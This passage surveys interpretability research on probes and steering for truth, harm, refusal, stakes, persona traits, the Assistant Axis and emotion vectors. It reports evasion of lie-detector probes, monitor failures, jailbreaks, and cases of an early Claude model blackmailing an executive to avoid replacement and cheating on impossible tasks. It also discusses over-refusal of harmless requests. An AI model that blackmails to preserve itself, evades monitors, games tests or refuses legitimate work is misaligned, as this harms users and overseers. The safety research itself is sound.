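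The direction a probe finds may also be the wrong one to remove. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe's direction down into sparse autoencoder features. Ablating features chosen partly for their activity flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as ablating the features best aligned with the probe.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another:

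1. Run the model on a prompt it answers correctly and save the activations.
2. Run it on an altered prompt that leads to a wrong answer.
3. Repeat the second run with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart.
4. Measure how often the correct answer returns.

In the bracket models, patching at the closing bracket restored nothing when done before the second layer's attention step and everything when done after it, so the models find the matching bracket in that step. Patching is good for locating a computation, but recovery doesn't show which property of the activation mattered, because the patch transfers all of them at once.

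Steering replaces the activation h with h + αd, where d is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. Its effect needs to be compared with that of random directions of the same length. Sahoo and colleagues steered between their reasoning types and scored 40.0% on a measure of recovered accuracy, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one.

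Strong steering along a direction may mislead even when that direction clearly has more effect than random ones. If a model hurls insults after someone adds a large "insult" vector, its later layers respond to that vector, but the model might never produce such an activation by itself. In Hanna and Ameisen's prose experiments, steering brought out some planning of a kind that the models seldom did without it. Better evidence would show that steering changes the behaviour even when it is no larger than the activation differences between ordinary prompts, and that ablating the direction weakens the behaviour where it occurs naturally.

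Results may not carry over from one model to another. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the directions linking a concept to its parent category were decodable in all four models tested, but they influenced Llama 3.1 8B's word predictions fairly strongly and Qwen3 14B's often only weakly.

### Conditions for calling a reading a belief

Lie detectors built on probes have a more ambitious aim, because they are meant to compare what a model writes with what it believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt two of them on LLaMA 30B. The first was a classifier trained on true and false statements about several subjects. At the last layer, it judged scientific facts, a subject absent from its training, with 83% accuracy. Its accuracy was 41%, worse than guessing, on negated versions such as "The earth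 doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53%.

The other method needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, with scores p⁺ and p⁻, to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two scores sum to one, and the second is smallest when one of them is near zero. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes met both conditions but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one, so the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

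More data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and most of the true ones are also commonly believed and easy to check online. Logical consistency can't distinguish "true" from "true and commonly believed" either, because for both properties, the probability that a statement has the property and the probability that it doesn't sum to one. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about shares. The investor makes accurate forecasts using only the uncle's advice, by reversing it, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them.

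In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, rephrasing changes nothing, and the method also works on combinations such as "A and B".
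- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

The classifier met the first condition on ordinary facts and failed the second. As weak evidence against uniformity, Herrmann and Levinstein cite differences between the truth directions for positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. They admit that uniformity is partly a practical condition, since a model could track truth piecemeal, in a way nobody knows how to decode.

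Use is the hardest property to test. In one example, a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper, given that it is raining. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence of use. But a belief's effect on behaviour depends on context. An accurate belief can help a model both to answer honestly and to deceive, so no single change in behaviour identifies a belief.

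### Word patterns and changes between layers

The negation failures came from probes that read one layer at a time. In March 2026, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, argued that this is a general weakness. A single activation mixes the words on the page with the results of reasoning about them, they say, and a linear probe easily learns the words. Their remedy is to read only the change at each layer,

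d_(t,ℓ) = h_(t,ℓ+1) − h_(t,ℓ)

for every token t and layer ℓ. Content that merely persists from one layer to the next cancels out. A small recurrent network reads the whole sequence of changes and predicts whether a proposed answer is correct.

In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, this classifier was trained on one set of questions and tested on eight others. Its average score was higher than a middle-layer linear probe's for all eight training sets reported. The classifier averaged 79.3% against the probe's 70.5% after training on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but its lead was under one point after training on CommonsenseQA. On a test of implicit hate speech, the classifier scored 84.2% and the probe 79.6%. The probe still scored higher on some individual pairs of training and test sets.

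It is less clear that subtracting the layers helps. After training on ARC-Challenge, the same recurrent network scored 83.6% on new datasets when given the raw activations, better than when given the changes between layers. After training on OpenBookQA, it did much worse with the raw activations (69.9% against 76.8%). Some of the gain over linear probes must therefore come from reading every token and layer with a classifier of 4.76 million parameters, the kind of flexible probe that Hewitt and Liang warn about. Oddly, the classifier trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%, so some quirk of format may still play a part. Damirchi and colleagues leave interventions to future work, so their results show that the information can be decoded but not that the model uses it.

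### When an alarm only has to predict

An operator who uses a probe as an alarm may argue that it doesn't matter whether the model uses the direction the probe reads. Sailors watch for a falling barometer even though it doesn't cause the storm. Similarly, if the probe's score rises before harmful answers and stays low otherwise, the operator can use it to stop those answers.

This is right as long as live requests resemble the test cases, the labels record what the operator cares about, and nobody has adapted the model or the requests to the alarm. It is most persuasive when a high score only sends a conversation to a second check, because the operator then needs known error rates more than a theory of the model.

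The reply that prediction is enough fails when the correlation breaks, as it would for the hostility probe if hostile users stopped writing in capitals. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many of eight published probes failed when models played characters with false beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that activation probes did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Training a model against the detector is a more serious problem, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model successfully trained to evade the paper's own detector. Prediction is also not enough if the operator wants to intervene along the direction, because removing information the model doesn't use won't change its behaviour. Accurate prediction also doesn't justify the claim that the model knew its answer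 was false.

An alarm based on a direction in the model's activations is somewhat more dependable when there is causal evidence that the behaviour depends on that direction. The model then can't easily produce the behaviour without its activations changing along that direction, whereas a merely incidental correlation can disappear when the wording changes. But ablation and patching establish this dependence only for the prompts and the model tested, and further training could give the model another way to produce the same behaviour.

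## What the layers hold about the request, the user and the situation

Contextual understanding is information in a model's activations about the circumstances of a conversation. It covers who is probably asking, how much depends on the answer, whether the request would help someone do harm, and whether the conversation looks like a test. It doesn't include any tendency to act on this information. If a user mentions having to be in bed by eight, and the activations carry the information that the user is probably a child, the model has the same contextual understanding whether it simplifies its answer or replies as it would to an adult.

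### Who is asking

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had no real conversations with these labels, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write 13,900 conversations with invented users. After the user's last message they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and probed the activation at its final token. At the best layer, the probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of held-out conversations, depending on the attribute. Accuracy generally rose with layer depth, which they took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text.

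Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much the wording alone gives away. A classifier that saw only short sequences of words from the same conversations reached 92% to 98%, and every one of these probes scored within its margin of error. Garg proposes judging a probe by the share of the available headroom that it recovers:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score that simple features of the text allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. In another of Garg's comparisons, published probes trained to separate true from false statements about the sizes of numbers scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier given only the wording scored 0.49 there. With that score as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the probes recovered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the headroom between them.

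For user attributes, the probes had hardly any room to improve on the wording classifier, because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat were instructed to make the conversations reflect the attribute. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The rise in accuracy with depth doesn't resolve this, since later layers can make information already in the wording easier to extract. A better test would be to train the probes on GPT-3.5's conversations and test them on Llama-2-Chat's, where the wording classifier's accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

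Chen and colleagues' steering results are stronger evidence. They trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's message and added the resulting directions at layers 20 to 29 while the model answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then correctly matched pairs of answers to opposite kinds of user in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Some effects would be hard for a user to notice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model offered both direct and connecting flights before steering, but said there were no direct flights after being steered towards low socioeconomic status. Pushing the activations along these directions therefore changes the answers, but a push at ten layers and at every token may be much larger than the differences between real users.

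Ordinary conversations can also lead a model to a wrong assumption about the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studied users who state who they are at the start and then discuss subjects that people associate with another group. Stereotypes led every model tested to assume a gender other than the one the user had stated. A probe that returns the wrong gender in such a conversation may be reading the model's assumption correctly. Operators who want to know about the user rather than the model's assumptions would do better to look at what the user wrote.

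### What is at stake

A conversation is high-stakes if the model's actions or answers could have serious real-world consequences. It can be high-stakes without being harmful, as when someone with no bad intentions asks about chest pain.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe for high-stakes interactions on Llama-3.3-70B. They had GPT-4o invent high- and low-stakes situations, write messages for each in varying tones, lengths and languages, and rate the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. They discarded messages rated from 4 to 7 and those GPT-4o was unsure about. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could label from giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial".

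The test data came from six outside collections, including medical notes, conversations with an assistant, and requests that involve software tools. GPT-4o labelled these too, and McKenzie and colleagues checked a subset by hand and found that its labels mostly agreed with human judgement.

Their main probe reads layer 31 of 80. It has to turn the activations x_t of many tokens into one score, which it does with two learned vectors, v and q:

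score = sigmoid(Σ_t a_t (v·x_t)), where a_t = e^(q·x_t) / Σ_s e^(q·x_s)

The product v·x_t measures how high the stakes look at token t, and the weight a_t determines how much that token counts. In one request, the word "jammer" scored high on v, but "research" and "purposes" received most of the weight, so the probe classified the request as low-stakes. Probes that read only the last token did consistently worse, presumably because the evidence about stakes is spread over the conversation.

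The probe's average AUROC across the six collections was above 0.91. It performed about as well as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters and used roughly a million times less computation, given that Llama-3.3-70B was already running. Prompted monitors with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues therefore don't recommend either type of monitor as the only safeguard where a false alarm would directly affect a user. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target setting improved the probe considerably, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor.

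The probe still depended on single words after the filtering. It classified a message about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery as high-stakes until McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests, and so did respectable language, as in advocacy of "responsible money laundering". An operator may also get lower accuracy than reported, because the tests leave out ambiguous conversations. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a good score partly measures agreement with GPT-4o about what counts as high-stakes.

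### Harmful requests from layer to layer

Some requests are harmful in themselves because a useful answer would help someone hurt others. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measured how this property appears across the layers of four open models. At each layer ℓ they computed a harm direction

v_ℓ ∝ S_ℓ⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe)

where μ_harm and μ_safe are the average activations for harmful and safe requests at the last token. The matrix S_ℓ describes how much activations vary within each group, so dividing by it gives less weight to differences that also occur between requests of the same kind. They then measured the cosine between the activation and this direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

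In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine for harmful requests stayed near zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers, and reached about 0.4 or more near the end. For harmless requests it fluctuated around zero throughout. Mohammad and Bayazıt summarised each request's sequence of cosines in seven numbers, such as its final value and the layer where it first became large, and trained a tiny network called HERALD to classify requests from those numbers. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct (100 is perfect).

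| Cosines used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of layers | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Last third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Final layer only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

The scores rise much less than the cosines. A cosine near zero can still separate two groups if it varies little within each, and the first third of the layers already scored about 80. Random directions came within a few points of that, so much of the performance doesn't depend on finding a direction for harm. Adding the change across layers to the final layer raises the score by only 1.5 to 1.9 points. For Mistral-7B, the final layer alone scored slightly higher than the whole last third, which suggests that differences of less than a point mean little.

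The signal also appeared at different depths for different kinds of harm. It became large around layer 7 for requests that disguise their purpose to get past a model's safeguards, and around layer 19 for social stereotypes. Mohammad and Bayazıt say the signal rises steadily for disguised requests because these requests reveal their purpose gradually. But they confuse the order of the text with the order of the layers. HERALD reads only the last token, where attention can draw on the whole request from the first layer. The early signal might instead come from a recognisable style that such requests share.

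*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports a different best depth. Its single-layer probes did best in the middle of the network, with an F1 of about 79, and worse at the last layer. Combining layers raised the score by 8 points. An operator would therefore have to test each model to find its best layers, or combine several layers.

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reported that probes on intermediate layers could identify harmful requests with up to 99% accuracy before the model began its answer, in tests on seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The 99% figure is a best case. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained one kind of probe on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and got an F1 of 99 on a collection of disguised requests, but only 83 and 84 on two broader collections. HERALD's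 scores on OLMo2-7B ranged from 73 to 99.5 across eight collections, so the choice of test matters more than most differences between methods.

Liu and colleagues found that the signal persisted when the model complied with the request. This matters more for safety, because it means a harmful answer doesn't imply that the model failed to detect the harm.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

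Most training sets for harm probes pair harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. A probe trained on them could learn either to recognise harm or to predict refusal, and would score equally well on similar examples either way. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by looking at harmful requests the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

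Zhao and colleagues read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that signal a chat model to begin its reply. At each place, they checked whether the activations for requests the model had handled wrongly lay closer to those for refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones.

| Request | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
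|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations sorted requests by harmfulness at the first token position and, a few tokens later at the second, by whether the model would refuse them. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

Steering a harmless request along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse it, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish the two. They gave the models a request to make a cake, then asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The researchers interpret the second result to mean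 that the models still judged the request harmless.

The second half of this result is ambiguous, because models also use the word "No" to refuse. Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" when the request was harmful and the correct answer was "Certainly". The direction may make refusal words more likely, whatever the model's judgement. In a discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues accept that the direction may mediate refusal in this shallow way. They expect that the model, without the instruction to answer in one word, would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes still reply with something like "No". This doesn't affect the first half, because a direction that only triggered refusals would be unlikely to produce "Certainly".

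*HARC* (2026) found in five model families that the harm and refusal directions are closely linked at mid-depth and most distinct in the late layers. A harm probe at mid-depth may therefore partly measure the tendency to refuse.

Recognition also seems to come from an earlier stage of training than refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with the assistants trained from them. Probes could already detect harmful requests in the base models, and assistant training did not systematically improve this. To measure refusal, they applied the logit lens before and after each step of each layer and recorded how much the step favoured refusal words over compliance words. In all 18 pairs, assistant training increased the extra push towards refusal that feed-forward steps gave to harmful requests. The median share of this push that came from the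 last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

In six models that write out their reasoning before answering, harmfulness stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only at the start of the answer. A monitor that checks for refusal during the reasoning would therefore detect little even if the model was about to refuse, whereas a harm probe could already raise an alarm.

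Removing refusal can leave a model's judgement largely intact. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B. Refusals fell from 25% of requests to none, while the model's moral judgement score differed by only 0.02. Zhao and colleagues found that retraining models to accept harmful instructions left their harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A harm probe can therefore still work on a model that no longer refuses. On one class of disguised requests, Zhao and colleagues' classifier for Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a text monitor.

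### A novelist and a security engineer

A request can have a dangerous subject but a harmless purpose, as when a novelist asks which poison a murderer in a Victorian village could plausibly have used and why the local doctor might have missed it. If the model refuses, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that its activations at the end of the question may still be closer to those for harmless requests. An operator who reads these activations alongside a refusal probe could then identify the refusal as a probable mistake, which the probe alone could not reveal.

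The harm reading would probably be higher than for a question about cakes. Weng and colleagues found that harmless requests which models wrongly refused had higher harm scores than harmless requests they answered, though still lower than openly harmful requests. A threshold set to catch every harmful request could therefore flag the novelist too. In an experiment, they reduced errors by using the harm and refusal readings together to decide whether to remind a model to be careful, to be helpful, or both. The average rate across three kinds of error was 38% with the harm reading alone, 35% with the refusal reading alone and 30% with both.

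Reblitz-Richardson's work suggests one reason a model might refuse the novelist even if it registers the novelist's innocent purpose. Swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests showed that refusal in OLMo-3 depended on a narrow signal for harm, while moral judgement drew on much more of the model's moral information. That purpose might therefore affect how the model judges the request without affecting whether it refuses. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal drew on broader moral content, so this explanation may not apply to other models.

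A probe cannot determine whether a user who claims to be a novelist is one, because a poisoner who typed exactly the same words would produce the same activations. The harm reading is at best an estimate of how dangerous the request is as written, and the stated purpose counts only as part of that text.

A security engineer asks for a program that tests whether a known flaw in the company's payment server is exploitable. This conversation is high-stakes because a careless test could take the server down, so a flag from McKenzie and colleagues' probe would be correct. One of their high-stakes training examples is a worried question about whether an exploit might disrupt an entire network. An operator who treated such a flag as a sign of malice would block the people who protect the system. When the stakes are high and the harm is low, a sensible response is to still answer, but with more care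 and perhaps a second check.

The harm reading is harder to interpret here than the stakes reading. HERALD scored between 91 and 96 on XSTest, a collection that includes harmless requests with alarming wording, so probes can do more than react to words like "exploit". But an engineer and an intruder may need the same program, and only the engineer has the server owner's permission. The engineer might not mention that permission, and since phrases such as "research purposes" can lower a probe's score, an intruder's false claim of permission might lower it too. The operator has to verify permission outside the conversation wherever it matters, as it does for any probe that looks for cyberattack requests.

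## Behavioural tendencies as directions in activation space

Two models can have the same information about a request and still act on it differently. When a user shares a weak business plan, one model might point out the flaws while the other praises it. Several research groups have looked for directions in activation space that correspond to these behavioural tendencies, as others had done for harm and truth.

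### Traits, states, roles and acts

Behavioural tendencies, also called traits, hold across situations. A model has a tendency to flatter if it flatters users about poems, tax returns and medical theories alike. Willingness to take risks would be another example. A single transcript can't establish a trait, because the same words could have a different source:

- An act is one piece of behaviour, such as one flattering reply.
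- A state is a temporary condition that makes some acts more likely, such as whatever changes inside a model after its fifth failed attempt at a program.
- A role is a character that the model plays, usually because someone asked it to.

A state should pass when the situation changes and a role should end with the scene, but a trait should persist in the next conversation, even on an unrelated subject.

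Suppose a screenwriter asks a model for a speech in which a tyrant justifies burning a city. The model is being helpful by writing the speech, and the cruelty belongs to the tyrant's role. While the model writes, its activations may lie far along a direction for cruelty, and a probe that reads them at those tokens may be quite accurate about the speech, but this doesn't show that the model tends to be cruel. A better test is to end the scene and ask something unrelated, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet as an example of an evil answer.

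A convincing villain's speech shows that a model can write fiction, but it doesn't reveal the model's own tendencies either. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) treats playing villains as a separate skill. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 turned two manipulative characters into people who snarl and shove, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits.

Some roles change a model's broader behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reserves the word "persona" for a stable, recognisable profile of dispositions, and treats most roles as a thin layer on top of one. It cites experiments in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort refused harmful requests, but a model in which the character had been induced more deeply did not, although both could have produced the same speech.

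### Finding a direction by difference of means

The usual way to find a direction for a trait is to compare answers that show it with answers that don't:

1. Write pairs of instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Have a second model score the answers, and discard those that don't show the intended behaviour.
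4. Average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers in each group.
5. Subtract one group's average from the other's.

The result is v = μ_trait − μ_opposite, where each μ is a group average.

Suppose, for example, that each activation has only two numbers. Two flattering answers have average activations of (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two blunt ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and their difference is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new answer at (1, 6) has a projection of 0.6×1 + 0.8×6 = 5.4, and one at (5, 0) has a projection of 3.0. Interpreting these values requires the projections of the two group averages, which are 7.0 for flattery and 2.0 for bluntness. The halfway point is 4.5, so the first new answer falls on the flattering side and the second on the blunt side.

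Subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, such as the subject of the questions, and keeps whatever differs between them on average, including differences nobody intended. If the flattering answers are also longer, the direction will partly measure length. Scoring the answers doesn't solve this, because a long flattering answer still passes the check.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (August 2025) turned this method into an automated pipeline that starts from a written description of a trait. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the pipeline produced vectors for seven traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The main three were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and the others were optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour.

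*Steering at the Source* (2026) gives working definitions of the three main tendencies. Evil means seeking to harm and manipulate people out of malice, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and hallucination means making up facts to appear knowledgeable. The definitions of evil and hallucination include a motive, but the model that scores the answers is given only their text. The resulting hallucination vector therefore can't show whether a model made up a fact to appear knowledgeable or made a mistake.

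An operator would most like to read a trait before the model starts to answer. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (*Neural Transparency*, 2025) built a tool that does this for people designing their own chatbots. For each trait, they used five pairs of instructions and 40 questions to find a vector in Llama-3.2-3B, then projected the activation at the last token of a chatbot's instructions onto that vector to score the chatbot on that trait. To test the scores, they had another model write instructions that called for a trait at levels from 1 to 5, and measured how closely the scores followed the requested level (R²).

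| Trait | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

These figures measure how well the vectors recover what the instructions specify, but not how sycophantic the chatbot's answers then were, which is what the designer needs to know. Karny and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best average fit on these instructions, so the figures are probably a little high. Short instructions got more extreme scores than long ones with the same meaning, which is an example of the problem with length.

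In the user study, people's predictions differed from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge their chatbots, but this follows only if the scores are right.

Persona vectors can also help identify training data that would change a model's character. In a study of emergent misalignment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and it began to express hostile views on unrelated subjects. A control model trained on secure code did not. Beckmann and Butlin explain this by noting that further training can have almost the same effect as adding a fixed vector to every activation. If moving along an existing "evil" direction is an efficient way to fit the insecure code, training will tend to shift activations that way, which will also change every other behaviour that depends on the direction. A developer can therefore project proposed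 training answers onto the vector and remove those that lie unusually far along it. This would be most useful for data like insecure code, which might not look malicious to a reader.

Another use is preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector during training so that training moves the model's weights less in that direction. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) trained models on data that raised a trait's rate from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the answers coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. Steering the original models while they answered usually brought the rate below 6%, though for hallucination in Llama the share of coherent answers fell to 40%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because only preventative steering had to counteract the harmful training. Steering also mostly made the models handle harmful requests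 more safely, but one sycophancy result for Llama was less safe, so a persona vector may affect refusal as well as the trait it is named after.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced the origin of these directions in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Those early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished assistant. The evil trait reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Assistant training therefore seems to adjust how strongly a model expresses traits it could already portray.

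### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that showed it, which gave one vector for full performances and sometimes another for partial ones. They then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most.

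Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards, ghosts and hermits towards the other. The default assistant lay almost at the evaluator end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of all fully played roles.

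In ordinary conversations, the directions that distinguish roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest presumably reflects subject matter and grammar.

To see what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Four kinds of message tended to cause drift:

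- demands that the model reflect on its own workings
- requests to describe its experiences
- requests to write in a particular voice
- emotional disclosures

In one conversation, Qwen drifted while a user became convinced that the model was conscious. It eventually told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

A model far from the assistant end of the axis isn't necessarily dangerous. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and a harmless question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Qwen was about equally far from the assistant end when playing angels and demons, but it gave more harmful answers as demons. Harmful answers were very rare at the assistant end, so the axis is better at identifying conversations that are probably fine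 than at picking out the bad ones.

Activation capping stops a model from drifting too far. Despite its name, it sets a minimum:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 4, an activation of (5, 0) has a projection of 3, which is 1 below τ. The formula therefore adds v once, giving (5.6, 0.8), which has a projection of 4. An activation of (1, 6) has a projection of 5.4, so the formula leaves it unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would have shifted both activations.

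Lu and colleagues capped activations in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later half of the network. They tested this on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved scores.

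The capping settings were chosen using these same tests, so the trade-off may be less favourable elsewhere. None of the tests involved fiction. With capping, Qwen still agreed to play a broker of inside information, but it steered the conversation towards legal alternatives. A screenwriter who asks a capped model to write a tyrant might therefore get a character who is too reasonable.

The effect of capping also depends on the language of the conversation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found a separate axis in Qwen3-32B for each of 31 languages. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, compared with 0.97 between two independent English versions. When the minimum was set on English text, the model's default state met it only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping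 would alter the activations, and an alarm with the same threshold would go off, even when nothing had gone wrong. The change to the activations would be largest in languages with little training text.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for states in Claude comparable to human emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

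The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, only the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking for back pain varied. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors also distinguish the user from the assistant. When a user was frightened or angry, activations at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with those just before the reply (r = 0.11), and "loving" was consistently higher just before the reply.

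The last token before the reply is a good place for a runtime reading. Emotion readings there correlated at 0.87 with the average reading over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. This result comes from only eight prompts, and it doesn't show that the readings predict what the model will do.

To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and computed an Elo score for each activity from those choices. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, vectors whose activation better predicted Claude's preferences also changed those preferences more when added.

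Steering also changed how often the model acted harmfully. In one set of scenarios, Claude acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time without steering, though the released model rarely does. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. A news report, Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior*, gives the rates as 72% when steered towards "desperate" and zero when steered towards "calm". It also reports that steering towards desperation raised cheating on impossible programming tasks from about 5% to about 70%.

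Strengthening an emotion direction did not always produce more of the same behaviour. Moderate steering toward "anger" increased blackmail, but with stronger steering Claude told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail.

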